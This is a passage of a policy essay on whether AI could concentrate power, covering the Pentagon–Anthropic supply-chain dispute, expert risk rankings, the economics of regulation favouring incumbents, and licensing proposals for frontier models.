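Power could also concentrate without anyone plotting to seize it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes concentration of power as a systemic risk, meaning one that emerges from how AI fits into society and that no single actor intended. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes one way this could happen. It is named after the resource curse, the tendency of governments that depend on oil or mineral revenue to become less accountable to their citizens.

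Most governments depend on people's work. They tax it, and they need workers to run the economy and the state, so they have a practical reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, a government could raise its money from a few AI companies instead, and citizens could no longer threaten to strike. The shift could be very large, since Davidson and colleagues estimate that about half of the world's output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour.

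The argument holds only if AI can replace most workers, governments can collect the proceeds, and dependence on workers keeps governments accountable. The third condition is the most questionable. Pensioners don't work, but politicians in democracies are often afraid to upset them. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. But it had strong institutions before it found oil, and most of its adults still have jobs. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they could survive if hardly anyone's work were needed.

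It is also unclear whether the companies would gain the power that citizens lost. If three developers paid half of a government's taxes, ministers would hesitate to break one up. But they might also tax the companies more heavily or take them over. The outcome would depend on which side needed the other more.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

A common reply to all these scenarios is that states have a monopoly on force. A company has no police or army, so it should lose any open conflict with a government. The United States government and Anthropic had such a conflict in 2026 over the terms for military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI.

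The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still forbade "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, told it to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms on February 24, and Anthropic refused on February 26, according to a later court opinion cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

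The government did much more than cancel a contract. President Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. On March 6 the department ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

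Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's need to choose its own AI suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses, MeriTalk reported. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind the government's actions "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In August she struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked both the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI noted in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

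The appeals court upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the department's action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed three major panel rulings that had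 favoured the executive since 2018.

So the government could hurt Anthropic badly, and AIER's objection to Zingales looks sound here. But the government didn't get the terms it had demanded, and it didn't ruin Anthropic, whose revenue kept growing. A court also stopped the most sweeping measures, though a government that ignored its courts could have gone much further.

The government thought Anthropic had some power over it too. The appeals court accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national security work, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). This fear is a milder version of the one about hidden loyalties. Anthropic replied that it can't control its models once the military has deployed them in classified settings, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on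 Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

If Anthropic is right about that, its restrictions work only if the military is willing to respect them. Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules against helping with coups into their government contracts, and they think leaders would find such terms hard to remove if the technology enforced them. The dispute is discouraging for that proposal, because when Anthropic insisted on two restrictions, the government tried to drive its products out of the whole defence industry.

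The department could order Claude's removal within six months partly because other companies also sell capable models. A monopolist would have been much harder to replace. But a government with several suppliers can also choose the one that objects least, so competition may make it harder for any developer to limit what a government does with AI.

### How experts rank the risk

Concentration of power ranks high among the AI risks that worry specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, run in late 2025, in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers.

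"Power centralization" ranked fourth for severity, averaging 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it (dangerous AI capabilities, reckless competition, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the order of the top four means very little. The experts estimated an 18 per cent chance that power centralization would lead to catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were (95 per cent confidence interval about 12 to 25 per cent), and an 11 per cent chance if they took pragmatic precautions.

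The 18 per cent covers more than the chance of a coup, because Saeri and colleagues defined the risk broadly enough to include rising inequality and an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Their definition of catastrophe covered $100 billion in financial losses as well as a million deaths or the global collapse of democracy. They also caution that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated predictions.

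The experts rated severity only for risks they had expertise in, and people who study concentration of power may be unusually worried about it. But every expert could choose from all 24 risks when naming their top three concerns, and 23.5 per cent chose power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent, so the concern evidently extends beyond specialists.

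## How a regulation can favour the firms it regulates

A leading developer that wanted restrictions on its competitors, as in some of the scenarios above, would not need a law that singled them out, because a rule that applies to every company can cost one company fifty times as much as another, relative to its size.

### A fixed cost and an exemption

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $30 million a year for staff, outside tests and record-keeping, regardless of how many customers the developer has. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with $30 billion in revenue, and 5 per cent for one with $600 million. If each would otherwise keep a fifth of its revenue as profit, the law reduces the larger firm's profit by 0.5 per cent and the smaller firm's by 25 per cent.

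Legislators can respond by exempting small firms. Here is the same law with an exemption for developers whose revenue is below $500 million:

| Annual revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 60% | 0 |
| $499 million | 6% | 0 |
| $500 million | 6% | 6% |
| $600 million | 5% | 5% |
| $30 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption rescues the smallest firm, which could hardly have survived the law. It does nothing for the $600 million firm, and it creates a jump at the line. A developer with revenue of $490 million that wins a $20 million contract earns another $4 million in profit and then owes $30 million. It would have to reach about $650 million before it was as profitable as it had been just below the line. Some firms will stay small on purpose, or sell themselves to a bigger company that already pays. The heaviest burden now falls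 on firms that are just becoming serious competitors. (A gradual phase-in would soften the jump.)

American businesses show a similar hump. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang (2022) used data on jobs and their tasks to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on complying with regulation. The average was 1.34 per cent. The estimated share was highest at around 500 employees, about 47 per cent above that of the smallest firms, and was lower again for the largest. Exemptions may explain why the smallest firms spend less, though the data don't establish that. The estimate leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants. A later brief by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic cites surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing, but small firms may well rely on them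 more.

Real compliance costs are rarely the same for every firm. Surveys of companies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, found typical costs of $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and $70 million for large ones, according to ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies*. Large firms have more data and more systems to bring into line. If costs rose in proportion to revenue, the law would not favour large firms in this way. The invented $30 million is therefore an extreme case, and assessing a real rule starts with estimating how much of its cost grows with the firm.

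### When an incumbent gains from a cost it also pays

A fixed cost explains why a rule might hurt small firms more, but not why a large firm would volunteer to pay $30 million. The standard explanation comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a short paper that the US Federal Trade Commission circulated for discussion.

In their model, one dominant firm competes with many small ones, each too small to affect the price. The small firms expand until their marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, equals the price. The dominant firm sets the price, taking into account that it will serve only the demand the small firms leave.

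Now suppose the dominant firm can do something that raises everyone's costs, such as getting the government to impose a product standard. The small firms cut back, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. (This is a sufficient condition, and the firm can usually gain a little more by adjusting its output afterwards.)

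How far the price rises depends on how customers and rivals react. At the dominant firm's original output, the model implies:

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)η))

Here Δp is the rise in price, ΔMC is the rise in the rivals' marginal cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity ε measures how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and η measures how readily rivals expand when it does.

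Suppose the dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market, ε is 0.5 and η is 1. The divisor is then 2.25, so a standard that adds $9 to the rivals' marginal cost raises the price by $4. If the standard adds $1 to the dominant firm's average cost, the firm gains $3 on every unit. If it adds $5, the firm loses $1 on every unit. If customers can easily do without the product, so that ε is 5, the price rises by only 67 cents and the firm loses money even when the standard adds just $1 to its average cost.

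Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs had several advantages over predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. The dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it profits even if every rival survives. It can also make the cost increase hard to reverse. Their examples include an industry-wide wage contract that raised costs more for small, labour-intensive firms than for the dominant firms, which relied more on machinery.

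A regulation can raise the profits of a whole industry while costing every firm the same. This requires that barriers keep newcomers out, that customers pay more rather than leave, and that the rule raises the cost of producing one more unit by more than it raises the average cost per unit. The price then rises by more than the rule adds to the average cost. An incumbent's support for a law that binds it as tightly as its rivals therefore doesn't show whether it wants to serve the public or to increase its profits.

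The model fits AI safety rules less well than people who cite it tend to suppose. In the model, price follows rivals' marginal cost, but a yearly safety test is a fixed cost, so it doesn't raise the cost of serving another customer. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* notes that the traditional literature dealt with variable costs, and extends it to fixed ones.

When the cost of a regulation is fixed, any gain to the incumbent must come mostly from rivals that close or never start. In the $30 million example, the large developer loses $30 million a year if every firm stays in the market. If the $600 million firm closes and a quarter of its sales go to the large developer, the large developer gains $150 million of revenue and, at a profit margin of a fifth, $30 million of profit, so it breaks even. It would also break even if weaker competition let it raise its prices by 0.1 per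 cent without losing customers. Neither condition is very demanding, but both depend on a competitor failing, which the law may not cause.

Salop and Scheffman measure welfare as the total gains to customers and firms. On that measure, a rule that raises costs and prices without increasing demand for the product is a clear loss. The measure leaves out harm to bystanders, so the model can show that a safety rule would profit an incumbent but not that the public should reject it.

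### Delay, discretion and products already on sale

Waiting for permission can cost an entrant more than the fee. An incumbent sells its existing product in the meantime, while a developer without sales still has to pay its staff and rent its chips. If those cost $20 million a month, a six-month review costs $120 million, four times the annual cost in the example.

A firm can also wait so long for approval that the opportunity passes. In 1967 World Airways asked the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, for permission to fly coast to coast at low fares. The board kept the application for more than six years and then dismissed it because the evidence was out of date. AI models become outdated much faster. But if the leader's next model has to wait as long as the follower's, the gap between them stays about the same. Delay favours the leader most when it can keep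 selling a better existing model, or when officials take longer to review applicants they don't know.

Vague rules give officials discretion, which large firms usually cope with better than small ones. The GDPR sets out principles and leaves each company to work out what they require. Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the evidence, report that about 80 per cent of German companies regard legal uncertainty as a key challenge. Six years after the law took effect, nearly as many had not fully implemented it. The law provides for codes of conduct and certificates that could reduce the uncertainty, and it requires the authorities to consider small firms' needs. But Martin and von Grafenstein say the authorities have made the procedures so complex that hardly anyone uses them.

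Dickinson also worries that officials may enforce a law selectively, and that changing a rule can become so laborious that agencies stop trying, which leaves in place rules built around early designs. These are reasonable concerns about any new regulator. But officials' discretion doesn't always help the biggest firms, as when the Defense Department used it against Anthropic.

Laws can also regulate existing products less strictly than new ones. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, about 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market without a safety review, while anyone who wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the government first. A cleaner substitute therefore faced a requirement that the older product didn't. Congress required systematic reviews of existing chemicals only in 2016. An AI law that exempted models already on sale would give their owners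 the same kind of advantage, but for a much shorter time, because a chemical can sell for decades, while few customers who need a frontier model will still want today's in three years.

### Airlines, occupations and drugs

Airline regulation combined most of these methods. A 1938 law gave permanent certificates to the sixteen main airlines already flying. Any other company had to persuade the board that "public convenience and necessity" required another airline. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic service and granted none, as Stephen Breyer recounts in *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982).

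The board also controlled fares, but only for flights between states. Economists could therefore compare its fares with those of airlines that flew only within California or Texas. In 1975 a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, while a regulated flight of the same length from Chicago to Minneapolis cost about $39. Good weather and heavy traffic in California account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

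The airlines kept less of the money from high fares than one might expect. They could not compete on price, so they competed by offering more flights, and many planes flew half empty. A rule can therefore keep out new firms and raise prices without making the protected firms especially rich.

Congress passed a law in 1978 that ended the controls on airline entry and fares. New airlines appeared quickly, but economic barriers remained. Many of the new airlines failed or merged, and four companies now carry most domestic passengers. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, continued to regulate safety as before. Flying kept getting safer, so its safety had not depended on the controls that kept competitors out.

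Occupational licensing is harder to judge because it may improve the product. Stigler had studied which occupations obtained licensing laws. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) estimated the effects of these laws by comparing occupations that some American states license much more than others. They found that licensing raised wages by about 15 per cent and cut employment by about 29 per cent. Customers valued the service more, which offset about 80 per cent of the price increase, but workers and customers together still lost about 12 per cent of the benefit they got from the occupation. These results apply to occupations that states treat differently, and provide little evidence about those that every state licenses, such as surgeons.

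Since 1962, American law has required proof that a new drug works, not just that it is safe. Peltzman's 1973 study *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* found that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year to about 16. Critics replied that drug discovery had also slowed in other countries. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) partly addressed this objection by comparing American companies with British ones. Smaller American firms became far less productive at research, while larger ones suffered much less. The largest seem to have benefited, because they gained more sales from weaker competition than they lost from slower research. This is close to what Salop and Scheffman's theory would predict, and it didn't depend on the large firms having asked for the law.

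### What Europe's privacy law did to competition

The GDPR offers more recent evidence, from digital markets. Since May 25, 2018, it has restricted how companies collect, share and use personal data. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) examined the outside companies, or vendors, that websites use for tasks such as showing advertisements and counting visitors. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made the scanner look like a visitor from France. The average site had 14.5 vendors just before the law applied, and about 15 per cent fewer a week later.

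Sites mostly kept the big vendors. When a site had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's and then dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the whole market rose 17 per cent, from 146 to 171. Both figures are very low because sites use many vendors at once, so the change is more informative than the level. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen slightly.

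Websites were the ones dropping vendors, and nearly three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, so a high fixed cost for small vendors isn't the most natural explanation. A website might think that a famous vendor offers a better product or is less likely to get the website into legal trouble. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without consent tools, so visitors' refusals to share data don't seem to have caused the change either.

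The effect on the whole market had disappeared by the end of 2018, although advertising remained about 6 per cent more concentrated than before. The rebound is hard to interpret because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore parts of the law. Johnson and colleagues also had only one scan from before the deadline and no group of websites that were clearly unaffected by the law. They therefore trust their short-run results more.

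*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that Google gained market share while most vendors lost it. But Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the GDPR made the social media market less concentrated between 2015 and 2020, after which the effect faded. The studies cover different markets, and Yang's period begins before the law existed, so neither result refutes the other. Together, however, they make it unsafe to generalise that privacy law increases concentration.

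The most dramatic claim comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of those available. The arrival of new apps fell by 47 per cent. Some of the lost apps would have succeeded, since the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 per cent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

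Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, reply that Google itself removed many of the apps. Google announced in December 2017 that it would start removing outdated apps, and the total in its store fell by more than 116,000 in a single day in March 2018, well before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable fall. Europe also provided less than 18 per cent of the revenue from Google's store, so it would be surprising if a European law had caused a third of the store's apps to disappear.

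This is a strong objection to the figure for apps that left. Janßen and colleagues have some supporting evidence, since apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as those that didn't. But the apps that left around that time had only about 3 per cent of total use, which is consistent with a clear-out of neglected apps.

The objection is weaker for the fall in new apps, because that happened in Apple's store too. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided against launching an app because of the law, which suggests a real effect but perhaps not one as large as 47 per cent. The study also doesn't show that big developers took over the business of those that never launched, so the fall in new apps isn't by itself evidence of more concentration.

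Broader reviews mostly suggest that the GDPR hurt small firms more than large ones. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (Yun, 2024) draws that conclusion from 31 studies and also finds modest gains in privacy. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) finds mostly harms to firms, along with some measurable improvements in privacy.

Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find little effect on innovation but changed their minds, even after rejecting several well-known papers as badly flawed. In one of the better German studies, firms' sales from truly new products fell by 0.9 per cent, while sales from products new only to the firm rose by 1.8 per cent. Small and young firms accounted for most of the shift. Other studies found that the monthly number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by 22 to 25 per cent relative to America, and that the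 drop was largest for the youngest and most data-dependent companies.

Part of the explanation is that an established company can ask its existing customers for their data directly. Newcomers have no customers to ask, so they often depend on data from third parties. When one established company asked its customers again after the GDPR, 72 per cent agreed to share some data, but only 3.5 per cent agreed to let it pass to third parties. A study of California's privacy law found a similar pattern in AI. Companies selling voice assistants did better after the law passed if they already had large stores of their own data.

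### Rules that help entrants

Some rules are meant to lower barriers to entry. Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of an American drug whose patent had expired often had to repeat expensive trials. Congress then allowed it to show only that its version was equivalent to the original. The Food and Drug Administration still had to approve each copy, but it required less evidence. Generic drugs have since gone from about a fifth of American prescriptions to about nine tenths.

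A rule can also help small firms compete with large, trusted ones by giving customers a reason to trust them too. When Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, many small banks wanted it and large city banks opposed it, because it made an insured deposit in an unknown bank as safe as one in a famous bank. A respected safety certificate might do the same for a new AI developer. A hospital can't easily tell whether the developer's model is reliable, and without a certificate it might just buy from the best-known developer.

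Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical study of whether the GDPR increased trust, and it found no increase. The law also gave people the right to move their data from one service to another, which should have helped new services attract customers, but hardly anyone uses that right.

The GDPR did create a new industry of companies that sell privacy software. On the websites that Johnson and colleagues scanned, the use of privacy vendors more than doubled, though from a tiny base. Several of the new companies became worth over $1 billion. Most of the successful ones are American, so the law did more for American entrants than for European ones. An AI safety law could likewise create business for testing companies, but that wouldn't help a developer that couldn't afford their services.

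### How far the comparisons apply to frontier AI

The website study is probably the most useful warning for AI. Businesses that build on a model may worry about their own legal liability and choose a well-known developer because that choice is easier to defend. Pico could then lose customers even if it complied perfectly and the government paid all its costs. The effect would be strongest while the law's requirements were unclear, and might fade as they became clearer.

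The fixed cost of compliance matters much less at the frontier than it did for small app developers. On one estimate, a leading training run cost about $1.5 billion in 2026. A compliance cost of $30 million is 2 per cent of that, so a company with enough money to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI can also afford to comply. But the same cost would quadruple the budget of a developer that spends $10 million to reproduce an older model. The law's effect on competition therefore depends almost entirely on which developers it covers.

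That can change without anyone amending the law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that a fixed line around today's most advanced models will eventually take in smaller firms that may not be able to comply. It puts the improvement in algorithms at around 400 per cent a year, while computing power also gets cheaper, so a capability that only the leaders can afford now might cost a tenth as much in a year. Its preferred solution is to regulate the companies at the frontier rather than individual models. A line based on revenue, like the $500 million in the example, would avoid some of this creep, but would miss a developer that had billions from investors and no sales yet. (Actual proposals draw the line in several ways.)

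Airline regulation is a weaker guide to AI. The Civil Aeronautics Board could keep out new competitors and set fares, so passengers flying between states had no airline outside its control to turn to. AI customers can download a Chinese open-weight model. As long as that remains legal and the model is good enough, an American developer that raised its prices would lose business, so it would gain little from raising its American rivals' costs, the strategy Salop and Scheffman describe. Customers would lose that alternative if a rule also restricted open-weight models, or if they needed a model for a task that only the newest closed models could do.

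Drug approval is closer to AI regulation in that both involve testing a product for dangers that customers can't see. But a drug stays the same for decades, and a patent gives its maker time to recover the cost of the trials. AI developers update their models almost every week. If each update needed approval, the biggest developers would suffer too, and might have the most to lose from delay.

The trust that a rule creates may also be worth less to AI developers than to dentists or banks. Patients suffer personally from bad dentistry, so they will pay more for a good dentist, which offsets some of the cost of licensing. Many of the worst harms from AI would fall on people who had never bought it, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and customers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers. A safety rule could therefore raise prices and discourage entrants, with no visible benefit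 in the market, and still be worth having because of the attacks it prevented.

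## Licensing and government approval of frontier models

A licensing law goes further than a required safety test because it forbids a company to act until officials give permission. If they refuse, a developer can't proceed, even if it can afford a $30 million compliance bill. This power to refuse makes licensing appeal to people who fear a catastrophe, but it also makes the idea look suspicious when a leading developer proposes it.

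Sam Altman proposed licensing in May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up a federal agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. That wording could cover training a model as well as releasing it. The agency would also enforce safety standards and could revoke a licence. He also said that a new law shouldn't stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, is sceptical of that remark because the most powerful technology companies often buy AI start-ups or hire away their founders.

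Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar appeal. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objected that a licence would not be enough, especially if it applied only to the biggest efforts.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper from July 2023, also considered licensing, but warned that it could centralise power in the companies that held licences. It therefore recommended that governments be able to stop abuses of market dominance and that they support wide access to low-risk systems. It also noted that regulators would need technical expertise found mostly in private companies, which could bias the rules toward the industry.

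### The case against a licence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They compared licensing to the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons and argued that, for AI, non-proliferation "only benefits incumbents". They thought governments couldn't enforce it, and that it would reduce competition and make AI riskier.

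Licensing would get harder to enforce as existing models become cheaper to reproduce, because a government would have to watch more computers each year. Concentration also creates risks. If hospitals, banks and ministries all depend on two or three licensed models, a flaw in one of them affects all its users at once.

Both halves of this argument are unlikely to be completely true, since a licence that everyone can evade protects nobody from competition. But a licence could fail in both ways if it kept out law-abiding start-ups and did nothing about criminals or foreign laboratories.

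Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, worried more about who would keep access. If a government stops a company from releasing a model, the company still has the model, and the government may have it too. Everyone else gets a weaker version or nothing. A rule meant to prevent misuse could then give a few people exclusive access that would help them take power.

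Adam Thierer of R Street prefers punishing harmful uses under existing law to licensing the technology, partly because licensing agencies have often ended up protecting the companies they license. Acting after the harm works well for fraud or discrimination, where a court can order compensation for the victims, but badly for a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

### Anthropic's aviation model

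Anthropic at first preferred laws that only required transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have demanded a lot of useless work. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He writes that in a rigid list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95 per cent of the effort.

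Anthropic's CEO now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence is the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, which found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. In June 2026 he proposed that governments regulate frontier models like aeroplanes. Developers would have to submit models for technical testing and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

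The comparison for licensing frontier models is the Federal Aviation Administration, which checks that planes are safe, not the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could compete. Limiting regulators to safety gives some protection against entrenching the leading firms, but not complete protection. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners. The cost of developing a plane probably explains most of that, but certification can't make it easier for a third company to enter the market.

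In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examine the Food and Drug Administration as another possible model for regulating frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which the maker must carry out a minimum of experiments and the government grants permission based at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple copy of the FDA's system would suit frontier AI poorly.

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly with the US federal government in mind. It would apply only to companies that meet both of these conditions:

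- they develop models that take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations of training);
- they earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These companies would have to test their models for four risks: that a model helps someone make biological weapons, that it helps someone carry out cyberattacks, that its developer loses control of it, and that it automates research and development in ways that make the other three risks worse or bring them sooner. Anthropic chose these because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and could come fairly soon. Its plan therefore leaves out fraud, discrimination and copyright, and Anthropic wants states to stay free to legislate on such matters.

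A covered developer would publish its safety procedures, a report on each significantly more capable model, and an overall risk report at least every six months. It would tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. It would also have to protect its models from theft.

Within six months after the law is enacted, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the full risk report, including the parts hidden from the public, and could use the company's most capable models. It would then publish its own review and say where it disagreed. Anthropic admits that a mature industry of such evaluators doesn't exist yet. It suggests public or pooled funding to build one, perhaps with licences for evaluators, and thinks a government agency might eventually carry out the evaluations.

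### How a government could block a release

Anthropic recommends the publication and evaluation duties outright, but offers the power to block a release only as a set of options. In the main version, an agency could act in four situations:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
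- the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer or bar it from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. Anthropic also lists possible limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court first.

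This isn't strictly licensing, because a developer that has met its obligations can release a model without waiting for approval, and the agency needs a reason to stop it. The outside evaluator reviews a risk report that may appear only twice a year, so a new model could come out between reviews.

In a July 2026 statement that Anthropic published, Amodei called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, which is closer to a licence. If a developer has to wait for an outside test every time, the evaluator's schedule determines when it can sell its product, even without a formal permit.

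The framework also leaves Howard's worry partly unanswered. Developers would have to report on risky models that they use internally, but Anthropic doesn't say whether a ban on deploying a model would also stop its developer from using it internally. Amodei accepts the general problem. He cites the East India Company as a company that took on some of the powers of a state, and doubts that either governments or companies can safely control AI alone.

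### Who would be covered

The companies above the threshold are probably Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Meta probably belongs on the list. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, puts its spending on AI infrastructure at an estimated $145 billion for 2026, and a company spending that much is unlikely to spend less than $1 billion on research. Microsoft and Amazon also earn far more than $500 million from AI, so the rules would apply to them once they trained a large enough model of their own.

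The compute threshold excludes fewer developers than it seems to. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which cost around $17 million at a rent of $2.50 an hour. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s, which could do the work in roughly four hours.

The financial condition therefore largely determines which developers the framework covers. Anthropic's yearly revenue would be more than 130 times the financial threshold at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up that rents $50 million worth of chips, trains a model with three times the threshold amount of compute and earns $100 million a year would have no obligations under the framework. Neither would a university, or a small business that adapts someone else's large model.

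Companies in between, such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada, are harder to classify because their status depends on their current revenue and research budgets. Some Chinese developers are probably above the threshold. If China's six leading AI companies together still earn a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, they average over $1 billion a year each. But an American agency would have trouble fining a company in Beijing, and Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective.

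If Pico, the hypothetical newcomer, has trained a model above the compute threshold but earns only $490 million a year, it has no obligations under Anthropic's proposal. When its next contract takes it past $500 million, it has to publish the reports, find an evaluator and build a security programme that can withstand spies as well as ordinary thieves. Anthropic proposes no grace period for companies that cross the threshold later, although it wants the agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

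The research condition would also cover entrants that have raised billions from investors but have nothing to sell yet, which a threshold based only on revenue would miss. Any serious challenger to Anthropic at the frontier would have to follow the same rules as Anthropic, because research at that level costs well over $1 billion a year. The exemption protects companies that build cheaper or less advanced models.

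Delay could cost such a challenger far more than the paperwork, which would be a minor expense. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research spends about $83 million for every month its first product is delayed.

### Voluntary review, and a licence in all but name

President Trump chose voluntary review instead. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", but the order he signed on June 2, 2026 forbids that approach. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyberattack and cyberdefence capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

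Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, a limited release that may come before the public one. This part of the order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order creates a substantial administrative system for voluntary review. A later administration that wanted compulsory review could ask Congress to make participation mandatory in a system that was already operating.

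Voluntary review can favour established developers too. An entrant can't easily prepare for a secret test, while a company that has already worked with the agencies has some idea of what they look for. The government and the developer would also choose together which partners get early access. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* warns of a "bifurcated AI" market, in which the best models go to a few companies that the government likes.

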